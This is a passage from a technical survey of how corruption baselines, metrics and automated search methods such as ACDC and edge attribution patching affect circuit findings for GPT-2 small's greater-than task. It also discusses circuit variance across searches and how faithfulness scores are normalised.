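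Both possibilities are consistent with 10.4 being absent from the original circuit, which Hanna and colleagues found by measuring probabilities. In either case, 10.4 can still affect GPT-2's output, but it is doubtful that the head helps with the comparison. To check, a researcher could restore 10.4 and plot the change in each year's logit. Averaging the logits on each side of the start year, instead of summing them, would also cancel any uniform boost and show whether an effect remains.

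### Heads with negative effects

In the 01 results on the year task, the only negative head is 10.7, and it appears only with KL divergence. These results therefore don't show the advantage that Zhang and Nanda claim for logit difference in finding harmful components.

Three heads are negative under noise when measured by summed logits. This supports the claim only weakly, because one of them, head 6.1, helps according to both other measures.

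On the greater-than task, KL divergence reveals head 10.7 and logit difference misses it, but the reverse can happen on the indirect-object task. In one experiment on that task, Zhang and Nanda replaced the first mention of the repeated name and the name that should be the answer with random names. They detected two harmful heads, 10.7 and 11.10, with logit difference and neither with KL divergence.

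On the indirect-object task, 10.7 is what researchers call a negative name mover, a head that lowers the logits of names in the prompt. It might do something similar with years. The hypothesis would be that 10.7 attends to the start year and makes GPT-2 less likely to repeat it:

1. In the 01 run, 10.7 lowers the logit of 01, which other heads have raised.
2. When the researcher restores its clean output, 10.7 lowers 41 instead.
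3. Nothing now holds 01 down, so it gains probability. If that gain is larger than the loss at 41, valid years lose probability overall.

This would fit the results for all three measures. The effect on summed logits would be small because only one of the logits in the sum would change. If the logit of 01 rose by 2, the score would fall by 2, whereas a head that added 0.1 to the logit of each valid year on the 1741 prompt would raise the score by 5.8.

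Valid-year probability could miss the effect because it is already low on many prompts in the 01 run. KL divergence is more sensitive there because it responds to proportional losses. Suppose the clean model gives valid years 90% of the probability and invalid years the rest. If the proportions within each group stayed the same, a fall in valid-year probability from 10% to 8% in the corrupted run would raise KL divergence by about 0.2 nats. A fall from 60% to 58% would raise it by less than 0.03 nats.

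The hypothesis also fits the absence of 10.7 from the noise rows. A noisy run would have no clear year for 10.7 to suppress, so restoring it would mainly lower 41, which is a wrong answer anyway. But it is easy to fit a hypothesis to a handful of detections after the fact, and the experiment doesn't show where 10.7 attends or which years it lowers. Restoring it could also raise KL divergence by changing the distribution among valid years or the probabilities of tokens that aren't years, and in either case it wouldn't harm the comparison.

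A similar guess for head 5.9, one of the two negative heads in the last row of the table, is that it is harmful because it copies the start year, though copying alone can't be enough to explain the harm. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the original study of the indirect-object circuit, classes it as a "fuzzy" induction head. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The year prompt ends in "17", and the earlier "17" came just before the start year, so a head that copied this way would promote 41, a wrong answer. But the helpful heads in the reference circuit also attend to the start year and raise its logit, so whether a head is harmful presumably depends on how much of its signal the MLPs use.

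All of these negative effects come from denoising, so they mean that restoring a head's clean output made a *corrupted* run score worse, perhaps because that output conflicted with the corrupted activations around it. Showing that a head hurts GPT-2 on ordinary prompts would require corrupting the head's output in a clean run and seeing the score improve.

### Why two studies that used 01 found different heads

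The row for 01 and valid-year probability is the closest match to the original study. Both use 01 as the replacement, and the study's metric, probability difference, usually ranks heads in much the same way as valid-year probability. Yet this row contains only three of the seven reference heads.

Changing the measure from probability to KL divergence adds one more reference head. Keeping probability and changing 01 to noise adds two. The gap of four between the original study and its closest match is larger than either, so much of the disagreement probably comes from other differences:

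| | Hanna and colleagues | Zhang and Nanda |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Corrupted values into a clean run | Clean values into a corrupted run |
| What they patched | Chosen connections at the last position | A head's whole output at all positions |
| Components tested | Heads and MLPs | Heads only |
| How they chose heads | Large effects in heatmaps | Probably two standard deviations from the mean |

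The direction of patching could strongly affect whether a head is detected, because MLP 8 gets the start year from each of six heads. If GPT-2's performance rose with the square of the share of those heads that carry the clean year, corrupting one of the six in a clean run would reduce performance by 31%, since (5/6)² is about 0.69. Restoring one of the six in a fully corrupted run would recover only 3%, since (1/6)² is about 0.03.

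The square is just an example, and the result would be reversed if the heads worked more like an OR gate, where one clean head is nearly enough. Zhang and Nanda's results suggest that 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1 can each help in a 01 run when every other head still has its corrupted value. They don't show that GPT-2 can do the task without 5.1, 5.5 or 8.8.

Head 9.1 may be so consistent because it depends less on the rest of the circuit. In the original search, it was the only head that stood out for its direct effect on the logits. Gould, Ho and colleagues, in *mechanistically interpreting time in gpt 2 small*, study how the model completes "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" with "Tuesday", and a comment on their post links this behaviour to 9.1. If the head also maps a number to the next one, it could make 42 more likely after 41 without relying on the MLPs, even while the other heads carried 01.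 However, the original study found that the circuit's heads mainly raised the logit of the start year itself, so this account of 9.1 needs a direct test on years.

Separately, patching a head's whole output instead of chosen connections can change which heads appear. Hanna and colleagues found six of their heads by measuring what each contributed through MLP 8. A whole-output patch also includes the head's effects through other routes to the logits, which can reinforce or cancel that contribution. If a head raises the valid-year probability by six percentage points through the MLPs and lowers it by three through another route, the total effect is three points and the head may miss the threshold.

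Patching every position could also reveal earlier parts of the circuit. The extended version of the reference circuit includes heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which process the start year at its own position, but none of them appears in any row. This is unsurprising with denoising, because restoring one of these heads leaves the start year's embedding corrupted, so later heads would receive a mixture of clean and corrupted information.

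Zhang and Nanda say they wanted to see whether patching helps find some important components, not to replicate the circuit. They tested no MLPs on this task, so their experiment can't show whether 01, noise or the choice of measure would change the apparent importance of MLPs 8 to 11, which carry out most of the comparison. Adding the MLPs to the same list could also have changed which heads passed, since a few very large MLP effects would have raised the threshold for everything else.

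In principle, a researcher could easily separate these differences by keeping the 01 baseline and the probability-difference metric fixed, patching whole head outputs in both directions, and then repeating both experiments with only the connections to MLP 8. Reporting the size of every effect, instead of listing the detected heads, would keep the comparison from depending on a detection threshold.

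### Which token to corrupt

Both corruptions in Zhang and Nanda's experiment alter only the start year, so the lists leave out heads that track other parts of the prompt. Their results on the indirect-object task suggest that the choice of which tokens to corrupt can matter as much as the type of replacement. Every combination of corruption and measure missed name-mover heads 9.6 and 10.0 when they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, but almost every combination detected both heads when they corrupted the two earlier names instead.

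They think corrupting different tokens traces different information. On the year task, altering the century in "1741" while leaving the final "17" unchanged would show which heads check whether the two centuries match. Altering the noun could show which heads adjust the answer to how long a war or a pilgrimage normally lasts. Neither experiment would test the comparison between two-digit years better than an 01 experiment does, but both could identify heads that help with the task and that no 01 experiment can reveal.

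*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) also calls its task Greater-Than, but it replaces the token at position 3 with a random one from the vocabulary and measures the log-probability of the correct next token. If its prompts follow the usual template, position 3 is "from" when counting starts at zero, or "lasted" if the model also receives a start-of-text token, so the start year would remain intact. A random token may be good enough for testing a fast approximation to activation patching, which is the paper's purpose, but heads found this way would not be comparable with those in the reference circuit.

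### Comparing numbers in Qwen2.5-3B

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) avoids several of these problems and studies a different model, Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers gave the model prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and looked for the heads that help it choose between "Yes" and "No". They chose this prompt format partly because the year template encourages behaviour that resembles copying from earlier in the prompt.

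Their corrupted prompt swaps the two numbers, which always changes the right answer from "Yes" to "No". Each prompt has just one right and one wrong token. On the year task, by contrast, the 01 corruption leaves all the original answers valid.

Bhardia and colleagues restored clean activations in corrupted runs, as Zhang and Nanda did, but they patched the heads only at the last position. They describe their score as a normalised logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers, but their formula contains the logit of only one token. A score based on one logit would also rise if a head raised the logits of "Yes" and "No" equally, even though the difference between them would not change.

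Two heads in layer 24 had the largest effects on 100 pairs of prompts. With four-digit numbers, restoring head 24.5 recovered 37% of the score, restoring 24.7 recovered 20%, and restoring the next head recovered 7%. The same two heads ranked highest with two-digit and eight-digit numbers. Path patching then identified 20.12 as the most important head feeding into both of them.

Heads 24.5 and 24.7 in Qwen2.5-3B seem to have a different role from the heads in GPT-2 small's year circuit. The two kinds of prompt are hard to separate in the input to layer 24, at least in a two-dimensional projection, but easy to separate in the two heads' outputs. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these heads help create the greater-than signal. In GPT-2 small, the heads mostly deliver the start year and the MLPs do the comparison.

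The result is less clear in Gemma2-9b-instruct, where the three highest-ranked heads recovered only 8%, 7% and 7%, and the signal began to appear in earlier layers. A rule based on standard deviations might still pick out a few heads, but a short list would misrepresent how the model does the task.

Bhardia and colleagues ranked the heads using one kind of corruption and one metric, so their study can't show whether heads 24.5 and 24.7 would still come first with a different corruption or metric. For the ranking, they also patched in only one direction, restoring activations from "Yes" prompts in runs on "No" prompts. Some of their other experiments did push the model away from the correct answer. Shifting the outputs of 24.5 and 24.7 along their main direction of variation moved the model's preference both ways and often flipped its prediction, and an appendix reports noising of each head's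 direct effect. Since the two prompts can exchange roles, a researcher could repeat the full ranking with activations from "No" prompts patched into "Yes" runs to see whether the same two heads come first.

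## How baselines and measures affect automated circuit search

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its heads, MLPs, input and output, too many to examine by hand, so automated methods test or score them all and keep those that seem to matter. The researcher still has to choose a baseline and a measure, and on the greater-than task this choice can change the result more than the search method does.

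### How ACDC works

Conmy and colleagues designed ACDC to work backwards from the output, as researchers do when they search by hand. On the greater-than task it works like this:

1. Run the model on the 01 prompts and store every activation.
2. Start at the logits and take one connection into them, beginning with those from the latest layers. Replace what it carries with its 01 value.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the altered one. If the replacement raises it by less than a threshold, leave the 01 value in place for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore the connection.
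4. Test the other connections into the logits the same way, then move back to the connections into MLP 11, and so on to the input.

The connections that remain at the end form the circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller one.

ACDC leaves earlier replacements in place, so the order of its tests matters. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model with an OR gate, in which either of two heads was enough to produce the answer. ACDC removed the head it tested first, because the other could still produce the answer, and then kept the other. If heads 5.5 and 8.8 could each supply MLP 8 with the start year in GPT-2 small, ACDC would test 8.8 first, remove its connection to MLP 8 and keep the one from 5.5. A head's absence from an ACDC circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

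KL divergence makes the search depend on order in another way, because it barely changes near the clean output. Suppose valid years start with 90% of the probability and each replacement lowers their log-odds by 0.1. The first replacement raises KL divergence by about 0.0005. If earlier replacements have already lowered the log-odds by 1, the next one raises it by about 0.014, roughly thirty times as much. With a threshold of 0.01, ACDC would remove the first connection and keep the later one, although both have the same effect on the log-odds.

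In the best-known greater-than result, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and all 68 belonged to the reference circuit. That run used probability difference instead of KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.01585, so ACDC removed a connection if doing so lowered the probability difference by less than about 1.6 percentage points. Conmy and colleagues' version of the reference circuit has 262 connections, so ACDC found about a quarter of them. The 68 connections include at least part of each of the circuit's five groups of components.

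### Agreement with the reference circuit

A single threshold gives only one circuit, so Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC over a range of thresholds. For each circuit, they recorded the share of the reference connections it contained and the share of all other connections it wrongly included. Plotting one share against the other gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect search and about 0.5 for a random ranking.

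They compared ACDC with two older methods, adapted for the purpose. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components it can replace while staying close to the model's output. Head-importance pruning estimates each component's importance from gradients and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Each cell of the table gives the area for connections, then the area for whole components:

| Replacement | Measure | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head-importance pruning |
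|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | KL divergence | 0.853 / 0.890 | 0.806 / 0.827 | 0.693 / 0.642 |
| 01 | Probability difference | 0.461 / 0.766 | 0.812 / 0.811 | 0.706 / 0.631 |
| Zeros | KL divergence | 0.701 / 0.887 | 0.163 / 0.134 | 0.693 / 0.642 |
| Zeros | Probability difference | 0.491 / 0.783 | 0.639 / 0.522 | 0.706 / 0.631 |

With KL divergence, switching from the 01 baseline to the zero baseline lowers ACDC's area under the ROC curve for connections from 0.853 to 0.701, but barely changes the area for components. ACDC seems to separate the reference components from the rest about equally well with either baseline, but to connect them differently.

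The same change reduces the area for subnetwork probing from 0.806 to 0.163, far below that of a random ranking. This could be because a search that replaces activations with zeros keeps components whose output is the same on every prompt, and the reference circuit leaves those components out.

The measure matters even more than the baseline for ACDC. With 01 prompts, changing from KL divergence to probability difference lowers ACDC's area for connections from 0.853 to 0.461. Subnetwork probing scores about the same with either measure when the baseline is 01, but probability difference works much better when the baseline is zeros. So no single ranking of baselines or measures holds for every search method.

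ACDC scores only 0.461 with the same measure that gave 68 correct connections and no wrong ones, partly because of how Conmy and colleagues drew the curves. Between two measured points, they assumed the worst performance consistent with both. A search that found a quarter of the reference circuit without error at one threshold, and returned the whole model at the next, would score only about 0.26.

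Probability difference probably makes such gaps more likely, because ACDC removes every connection whose replacement raises the score, however low the threshold. Many connections have tiny effects in one direction or the other, so this rule excludes those that happen to hurt performance slightly. With KL divergence, a departure from the clean output in either direction initially counts against removal.

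Even the best areas in the table are less impressive than they look, because the reference circuit is a small part of the model. Wrongly including 1% of the other connections would add about 320, more than the entire reference circuit. A search could therefore have a large area even if most of the connections it returned were wrong. For someone who wants to read a small circuit, the 68-connection result is more useful than the area of 0.853, although it leaves out about three quarters of the reference circuit.

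### Is the comparison circular?

The original study found the reference circuit by replacing start years with 01 and measuring probability difference. If researchers treat this circuit as the correct answer, searches that make the same choices have an advantage. A search with zeros might correctly find a component that gives GPT-2 a constant push towards late years, but it would still count as an error. The fall from 0.853 to 0.701 therefore shows only that ACDC with zeros agrees less with a circuit found using 01, not that it works worse.

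The results fit this objection better for the baseline than for the measure. ACDC has the lowest area of its four combinations with the 01 baseline and probability difference, even though the original study used both. One reason may be that the original researchers looked for large effects in heatmaps, whereas ACDC removes connections one after another and discards any that lower the score.

One argument for the comparison is that the reference circuit also passed separate tests. When Conmy and colleagues kept only its 262 connections and gave the rest of the model 01 values, the probability difference was 72%, compared with 84% for the full model on the same prompts, and the KL divergence was 0.078. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) note in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that the original study also reported that the circuit generally worked on versions of the task about prices and rising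 number sequences.

These tests show that the reference circuit isn't just an accident of one search, but they also used 01 replacements. The logit-lens results are more independent because they need no corrupted prompt. They support the claim that MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years above the start year, but they can't confirm a list of 262 separate connections. Conmy and colleagues often filled in that list by connecting every component in one group to every component in another, so a search could score lower for leaving out a connection that nobody had tested individually.

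Agreement with the reference circuit is therefore good evidence about the late MLPs but much weaker evidence about individual connections. It is also a poor way to choose between the 01 and zero baselines.

### Estimating patches with gradients

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every connection it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effects of all the connections at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores a connection as:

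Score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · (gradient of the measure at the clean activation)

The dot product multiplies the activation and gradient vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The gradient is the rate at which the measure changes as the activation changes, so the product is a linear estimate of the patch's effect. EAP scores every connection this way, averages the scores over prompts, and keeps the connections with the largest scores, whether positive or negative.

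The baseline affects the score by determining the activation change. Head 7.10's output on the 1741 prompt is m + d(41), where m is its average output and d(41) is what the start year adds. Replacing this output with its 01 value changes it by d(01) − d(41). Replacing it with zeros changes it by −m − d(41), so a large average output can give the head a high score even if the head carries little information about the year.

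The measure affects a connection's score in edge attribution patching (EAP) through the gradient, which is the same for every connection into a given input. For example, MLPs 8 and 9 both add their outputs to the input of MLP 10, so their connections to it can have different scores only if their activation changes differ. If the gradient at that input is too small, EAP underestimates the effects of both connections.

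Edge attribution patching (EAP) assumes that the metric's slope stays constant throughout a patch, which is a problem for probabilities near 0 or 1. If V is the probability of valid years, its rate of change with respect to the log-odds is V(1 − V). This is 0.25 when V is 0.50, but only about 0.01 when V is 0.99. Suppose a patch would lower the log-odds by 4 on a prompt where V is 0.99. V would fall by about 35 percentage points, but the straight-line estimate is only 4 points. An exact patch would also show some saturation, but EAP can make it much worse.

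KL divergence does not work with EAP because it is at its minimum on the clean run. The gradient there is zero, so every connection gets a score of zero, whatever the baseline. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific measures. A researcher who moves from ACDC to EAP may have to give up KL divergence for the same reason.

This also casts doubt on some of the figures for head-importance pruning. Conmy and colleagues describe its score as activation change times gradient at the clean input, which should give zero for every component under KL divergence. The published ranking must then depend on rounding errors or on a detail the formula omits. The method's greater-than figures are also identical to three decimal places with the 01 and zero baselines, although the activation changes differ. The matching figures are not good evidence that the method is insensitive to the baseline.

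Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on greater-than, the indirect-object task and a Python documentation task, again treating the manual circuits as correct. EAP had the largest area on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did best on the other. But EAP's estimates were inaccurate on the Python task, where it was feasible to patch every connection. They were only weakly related to the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large.

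### Integrated gradients

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov address the problem of flat gradients by measuring the gradient at several points between the two prompts. Their method, EAP-IG, borrows this idea from integrated gradients, an older technique for working out which parts of an input affect a model's output. For a connection from component u to component v, the score is:

Score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) × [sum, for k = 1 to m, of the gradient at v's input when the model receives x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)]

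Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and 01 prompts, x and x′ are the two prompts' token embeddings, and m is the number of steps. With five steps, the first input is one fifth clean and four fifths corrupted, and the last is fully clean.

The next table continues the example of a patch that lowers the log-odds by 4, assuming for simplicity that the log-odds move in a straight line between the two prompts:

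| Valid-year probability before | Actual fall | EAP estimate | EAP-IG estimate, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 35 points | 4 points | 26 points |
| 0.50 | 48 points | 100 points | 57 points |

EAP makes the patch look about 25 times as important on the uncertain prompt as on the confident one. The actual ratio is about 1.4, and the EAP-IG estimates give a ratio of about 2.2. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence, because the output on a blended input differs from the clean output, so the gradient there is generally not zero.

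However, EAP-IG's blended inputs may take the model into unfamiliar states, which is also a concern with Gaussian noise. On greater-than, the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the start year, so EAP-IG gives GPT-2 an embedding partway between those of 41 and 01, which isn't the embedding of 21 or any other year. The concern is probably weaker than with Gaussian noise, since the mixture contains two real years.

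Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov tested the method on 1,000 greater-than prompts. They scaled each circuit's probability difference so that 0 matched the full model on 01 prompts and 1 matched it on clean prompts. The unscaled scores were −46% and 81%. (The first figure is direct evidence that 01 prompts push GPT-2 towards years that are wrong for the original prompt, as the original study expected.)

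Small EAP-IG circuits scored about 0.1 higher than EAP circuits of the same size, which on this scale is about 13 percentage points of probability difference. EAP-IG also found more of the reference circuit and included fewer wrong components and connections. Circuits based on exact patches of each connection were not clearly better than those from EAP-IG, perhaps because patching connections one at a time misses how they work together.

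EAP-IG needed at least three steps to work well on greater-than. With two steps, it uses the gradients at the clean input and at the halfway point. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov also tried averaging the gradients at only the clean and 01 inputs, and this worked about as well as five-step EAP-IG. The method seems to need some information from near the corrupted end. The corrupted prompt therefore affects the score both by setting the activation change and by changing where the method measures the gradient.

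Their results also suggest that overlap alone is not enough to judge a circuit. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the reference circuit's components was only 51% faithful. A search can find nearly all the right heads and MLPs and still miss necessary connections.

### How much do discovered circuits vary?

The studies so far mostly report one circuit for each combination of settings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) instead produced many greater-than circuits for GPT-2 small by varying the sample of prompts, the baseline, the gradient method, the method of combining scores across prompts and the rule for selecting connections.

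Across 330 circuits, only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections ever appeared. The searches thus agreed that nearly all connections were unimportant, but they disagreed about most of the remaining ones. About half of the 464 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30%. The published list contains four connections with a frequency above 80%, although an accompanying caption counts seven:

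| Connection | Share of circuits |
|---|---|
| MLP 10 to the logits | 91.5% |
| MLP 9 to MLP 10 | 89.1% |
| Head 9.9 to the logits | 83.9% |
| MLP 3 to MLP 4 | 83.0% |

The two most frequent connections fit the original account, in which MLP 10 had a large direct effect and depended mostly on MLPs 8 and 9. The heads fit it much less well. Head 9.9 isn't in the reference circuit, and the connection from head 9.1 to the logits appeared in only 51.8% of the circuits. Of the seven reference heads, only 9.1 and 8.8 have connections among the 50 most frequent.

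These percentages depend on which settings Méloux and colleagues included and how often they used each one, so they don't measure the probability that a connection is real. Patching head 9.9 with ordinary replacement years, such as 63 for 41, would still be useful. If this had little effect, the head's high frequency would probably come from the gradient estimates or the other baselines.

Changing everything at once also hides which choice matters most. Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on greater-than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a newer and larger model, using either corrupted activations or mean activations and keeping the other settings the same. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either.

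The circuit found with corrupted activations had 16 connections, and the one found with means had 28. Their overlap was 0.571, which equals 16/28, so switching from corrupted activations to means must have added 12 connections without removing any. The two circuits had almost the same error rate, 0.20 and 0.19.

Other choices made a bigger difference. When the researchers kept corrupted activations but combined scores across prompts by median instead of sum, the overlap with the 28-connection circuit fell to 0.086. Méloux and colleagues attribute this to changing both the baseline and how scores are combined. Most of the fall seems to come from the median, since changing only the baseline left an overlap of 0.571. Using a separate mean for each token position, instead of one for all positions, gave an overlap of 0.298 and more than doubled the error rate, to 0.41.

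(An error here means that the circuit and the full model give different answers. On greater-than, both answers can be valid, so an error rate of 0.20 doesn't mean that the circuit fails the comparison on a fifth of the prompts.)

The sample of prompts matters too. The next table gives the average overlap between greater-than circuits when Méloux and colleagues repeated EAP-IG on different data:

| Model | Same prompts, resampled with repeats | Newly generated prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
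|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

They tentatively suggest an average overlap above 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and both models fall far short of it. But resampling with repeats is meant to imitate collecting new data, so it is odd that newly generated prompts gave much higher overlaps. The datasets may have differed in size or variety. Some variation is also expected with 01 replacements because they do more damage when the start year is late, so a sample with more late start years gives more weight to connections that matter for those years.

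Better estimates can remove some of the variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at each step, even if the activation changes almost entirely in one step. Suppose an activation changes by 1, all of it during the last of five steps, and the gradient is 1 during the first four steps and 0 during the last. The change has no effect on the measure, but EAP-IG gives it a score of 0.8. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by the activation change in that step and gives a score of 0.

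Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each of three tasks, including greater-than, and ran CEAP and EAP-IG on four models. Overall, circuits found with CEAP overlapped at least as much from sample to sample as those found with EAP-IG. But better estimates can't make circuits agree if the model processes the prompts differently. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, the circuits grouped by sentence template, including on greater-than in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

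This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.85 for paraphrased prompts in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The models and search methods differ, and so does the unit of comparison. Méloux and colleagues combined scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

Circuits with different connections can still implement the same mechanism. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov compared circuits for the year, price and number-sequence versions of the task. The circuits' connections had a Jaccard overlap of only about 0.4, yet each circuit also worked well on the other versions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Pythia models on sequence copying and subject–verb agreement. Circuits found using common words had different connections from those found using rare words, but the circuits were largely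 interchangeable.

A researcher could apply the same test to the choice of baseline on greater-than. They would find one circuit using the 01 baseline and another using mean activations, then run each circuit with the other's replacement values. If both still gave valid years, the differences between their connections would be weak evidence that the two searches had found different mechanisms.

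## How the baseline changes the score of a finished circuit

Researchers usually test a finished circuit's faithfulness by running the model on clean prompts while replacing the values on every connection outside the circuit with values from the baseline. Even the 262-connection version of the reference circuit contains less than 1% of GPT-2 small's connections, so the baseline supplies the values on nearly all of them.

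### The original test

Hanna and colleagues ran this test with 01. The circuit's own paths carried information from the clean prompt, and everything else received the 01 prompt. The circuit's four MLPs therefore got a mixture of the true start year from its seven heads and 01 from components outside it. The probability difference was 72.7%, which Hanna and colleagues give as 89.5% of the full model's score. (Dividing by their published figure of 81.7% gives 89.0%.)

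Cutoff sharpness was 6.0% for GPT-2 and 8% for the circuit, so the circuit separates the years just before and after the start year more sharply. The circuit's score is about 133% of the model's, so such percentages can't be the share of the mechanism that the circuit contains.

A high score would also mean little if any set of components could reach it. Hanna and colleagues tested other circuits of similar size in the same part of the model. Circuits with none of the reference heads or none of the reference MLPs performed very poorly, because they had no known route from the start year to the logits. Among circuits that kept a route, performance improved with each additional reference component, and the MLPs made the biggest difference.

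In the reverse test, they gave 01 inputs only to the circuit and the score was −36.6%, so they concluded that the circuit is also necessary for the task.

### Why the reverse test gives a negative score

Losing the start year isn't enough to produce a clearly negative score. Suppose a model gives the same answer, y, on every prompt. Over the start years from 02 to 98, its average probability difference is:

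(2y − 101) / 97

This is −61% if the model always answers 21, −1% if it always answers 50, and +61% if it always answers 80. If the model spreads its probability over several years from 02 to 99, y is the probability-weighted average of those years.

A neutral baseline would remove the start year without favouring early or late answers. If the model's answers were then spread evenly over 02 to 99, they would average 50.5 and the score would be zero. If the model instead gave a mixture of its ordinary answers, the average might be around 60, because start years average 50 and GPT-2 favours the years soon after them. The score would then be about +20%. A baseline that stopped the model from producing years at all would also give a score of zero, so a score near zero can have different causes.

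The 01 prompt pulls the average answer down. The full model scores −46% on 01 prompts, which corresponds to an average answer of about 28 if nearly all the probability is on two-digit years. So 01 prompts should produce a negative score if the circuit controls the answer.

In the reverse test, the score's distance from −46% is more informative than its minus sign. Giving 01 to the circuit alone produces most of the drop in score seen when the whole model gets 01, which is good evidence that the start year affects the answer mainly through the circuit. With a neutral baseline, an equally necessary circuit might score +20% in the reverse test. Someone who divided this by 81.7% could wrongly conclude that a quarter of the ability remained.

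### Normalised faithfulness

Normalised faithfulness avoids that mistake by measuring from the corrupted score instead of from zero. In Wu and colleagues' version, it is:

Faithfulness = (M_circuit − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

The circuit's normalised score is (M_circuit − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted), where M is the chosen measure, such as probability difference. M_clean and M_corrupted are the full model's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts, and M_circuit is the score on the clean prompt when everything outside the circuit has corrupted values. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov used this scale, on which the corrupted score is 0 and the clean score is 1. Wu and colleagues mostly report *unfaithfulness*, the absolute difference between this ratio and 1, so a circuit that scores higher than the model also counts as unfaithful.

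On a scale from the corrupted score of −46% to 81%, the original test's 72.7% becomes a faithfulness of about 93%, and the reverse test's −36.6% becomes about 7%. These values are approximate because the figures come from different sets of prompts. If the corrupted score had been zero, the same 72.7% would have become about 90%. A baseline that favours wrong answers more strongly therefore gives the same raw score a higher faithfulness.

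Like the normalised logit measure, this ratio becomes unstable when the start year is near 01, because the two end points are then close together.

Suppose that GPT-2 scores 100% on every clean prompt and a circuit scores 90% on every one. Its unfaithfulness on a prompt is then 10 points divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores. The table uses the two simplified 01 runs from earlier, in which the model spreads its probability evenly over 02 to 99 or over 02 to 21:

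| Start year | Gap, spread over 02–99 | Unfaithfulness | Gap, spread over 02–21 | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02 | 2 points | 4.90 | 10 points | 1.00 |
| 05 | 8 points | 1.23 | 40 points | 0.25 |
| 20 | 39 points | 0.26 | 190 points | 0.05 |
| 41 | 82 points | 0.12 | 200 points | 0.05 |
| 90 | 182 points | 0.06 | 200 points | 0.05 |

The circuit makes the same error on every prompt, but it looks 20 to 90 times worse at 02 than at 90. In the real model, the gap at 02 could be even smaller, or negative, because the clean scores also vary.

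### Averaging before or after dividing

A researcher can divide on each prompt and then average the ratios, or average the scores first and divide once. For the imaginary circuit above, if the 01 run spreads its probability over 02 to 99, the unfaithfulness over all start years is 0.26 when averaging the ratios and 0.10 when averaging the scores first. If the 01 run favours near years, the figures are 0.08 and 0.06, so the choice matters less.

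Wu and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts before taking the ratio, as Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov did on this task, for two reasons. First, most search methods average each connection's score over prompts, so they look for a circuit that reproduces the model's total behaviour, and the test should measure the same thing. Second, a huge ratio on a single prompt usually comes from a tiny denominator.

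Wu and colleagues' clearest example is subject–verb agreement, where GPT-2 small must choose between singular and plural verbs. On one prompt, a circuit with 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, but this rose to around 80 as they *added* connections. Across prompts, the ratio tended to be worst where the gap was smallest, while the undivided difference between the circuit and the model tended to be larger where the gap was larger. They report that these trends held well across their tasks, including greater-than in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, where they also used 01 prompts.

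Besides division, their explanation includes the fact that importance is spread more evenly over the model's connections on prompts with a small gap, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share of the total. On greater-than, this would give low start years a second disadvantage.

Averaging first also has a drawback, because it weights each prompt by its gap. The start years from 02 to 09 make up about 8% of the range, but they contribute only 0.8% and 2.1% of the summed gap in the two simplified cases. A circuit that gave the same output as the 01 run on all of these years, and so failed on them, could still have a faithfulness of about 99% in the first case and 98% in the second.

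Averaging a circuit's score across decades may hide missing connections. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different templates on greater-than, but they list only one wording for the task, "The NOUN lasted from the year 13xy to the year 13", with the label "x", so the templates are probably decades of start years. If GPT-2 handles the years below 10 with partly different connections, an averaged score would barely change if a circuit omitted them. Reporting the raw shortfall for each decade would reveal the omission without dividing by a tiny gap.

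### Do the rankings survive a change of baseline?

The replacement value is only one of six choices that Miller and colleagues list for tests of this kind. The others are how finely to divide the model; whether to replace components, connections or whole paths; which token positions to alter; whether to corrupt a clean run or repair a corrupted one; and whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies, including the greater-than study, and no two had made the same six choices. In their main case study, on the indirect-object circuit, apparently minor changes to the method greatly affected the score.

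*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing the baseline changes the ranking of circuits on greater-than and 13 other tasks. If a new baseline shifted every circuit's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and researchers could still use the scores to choose between circuits.

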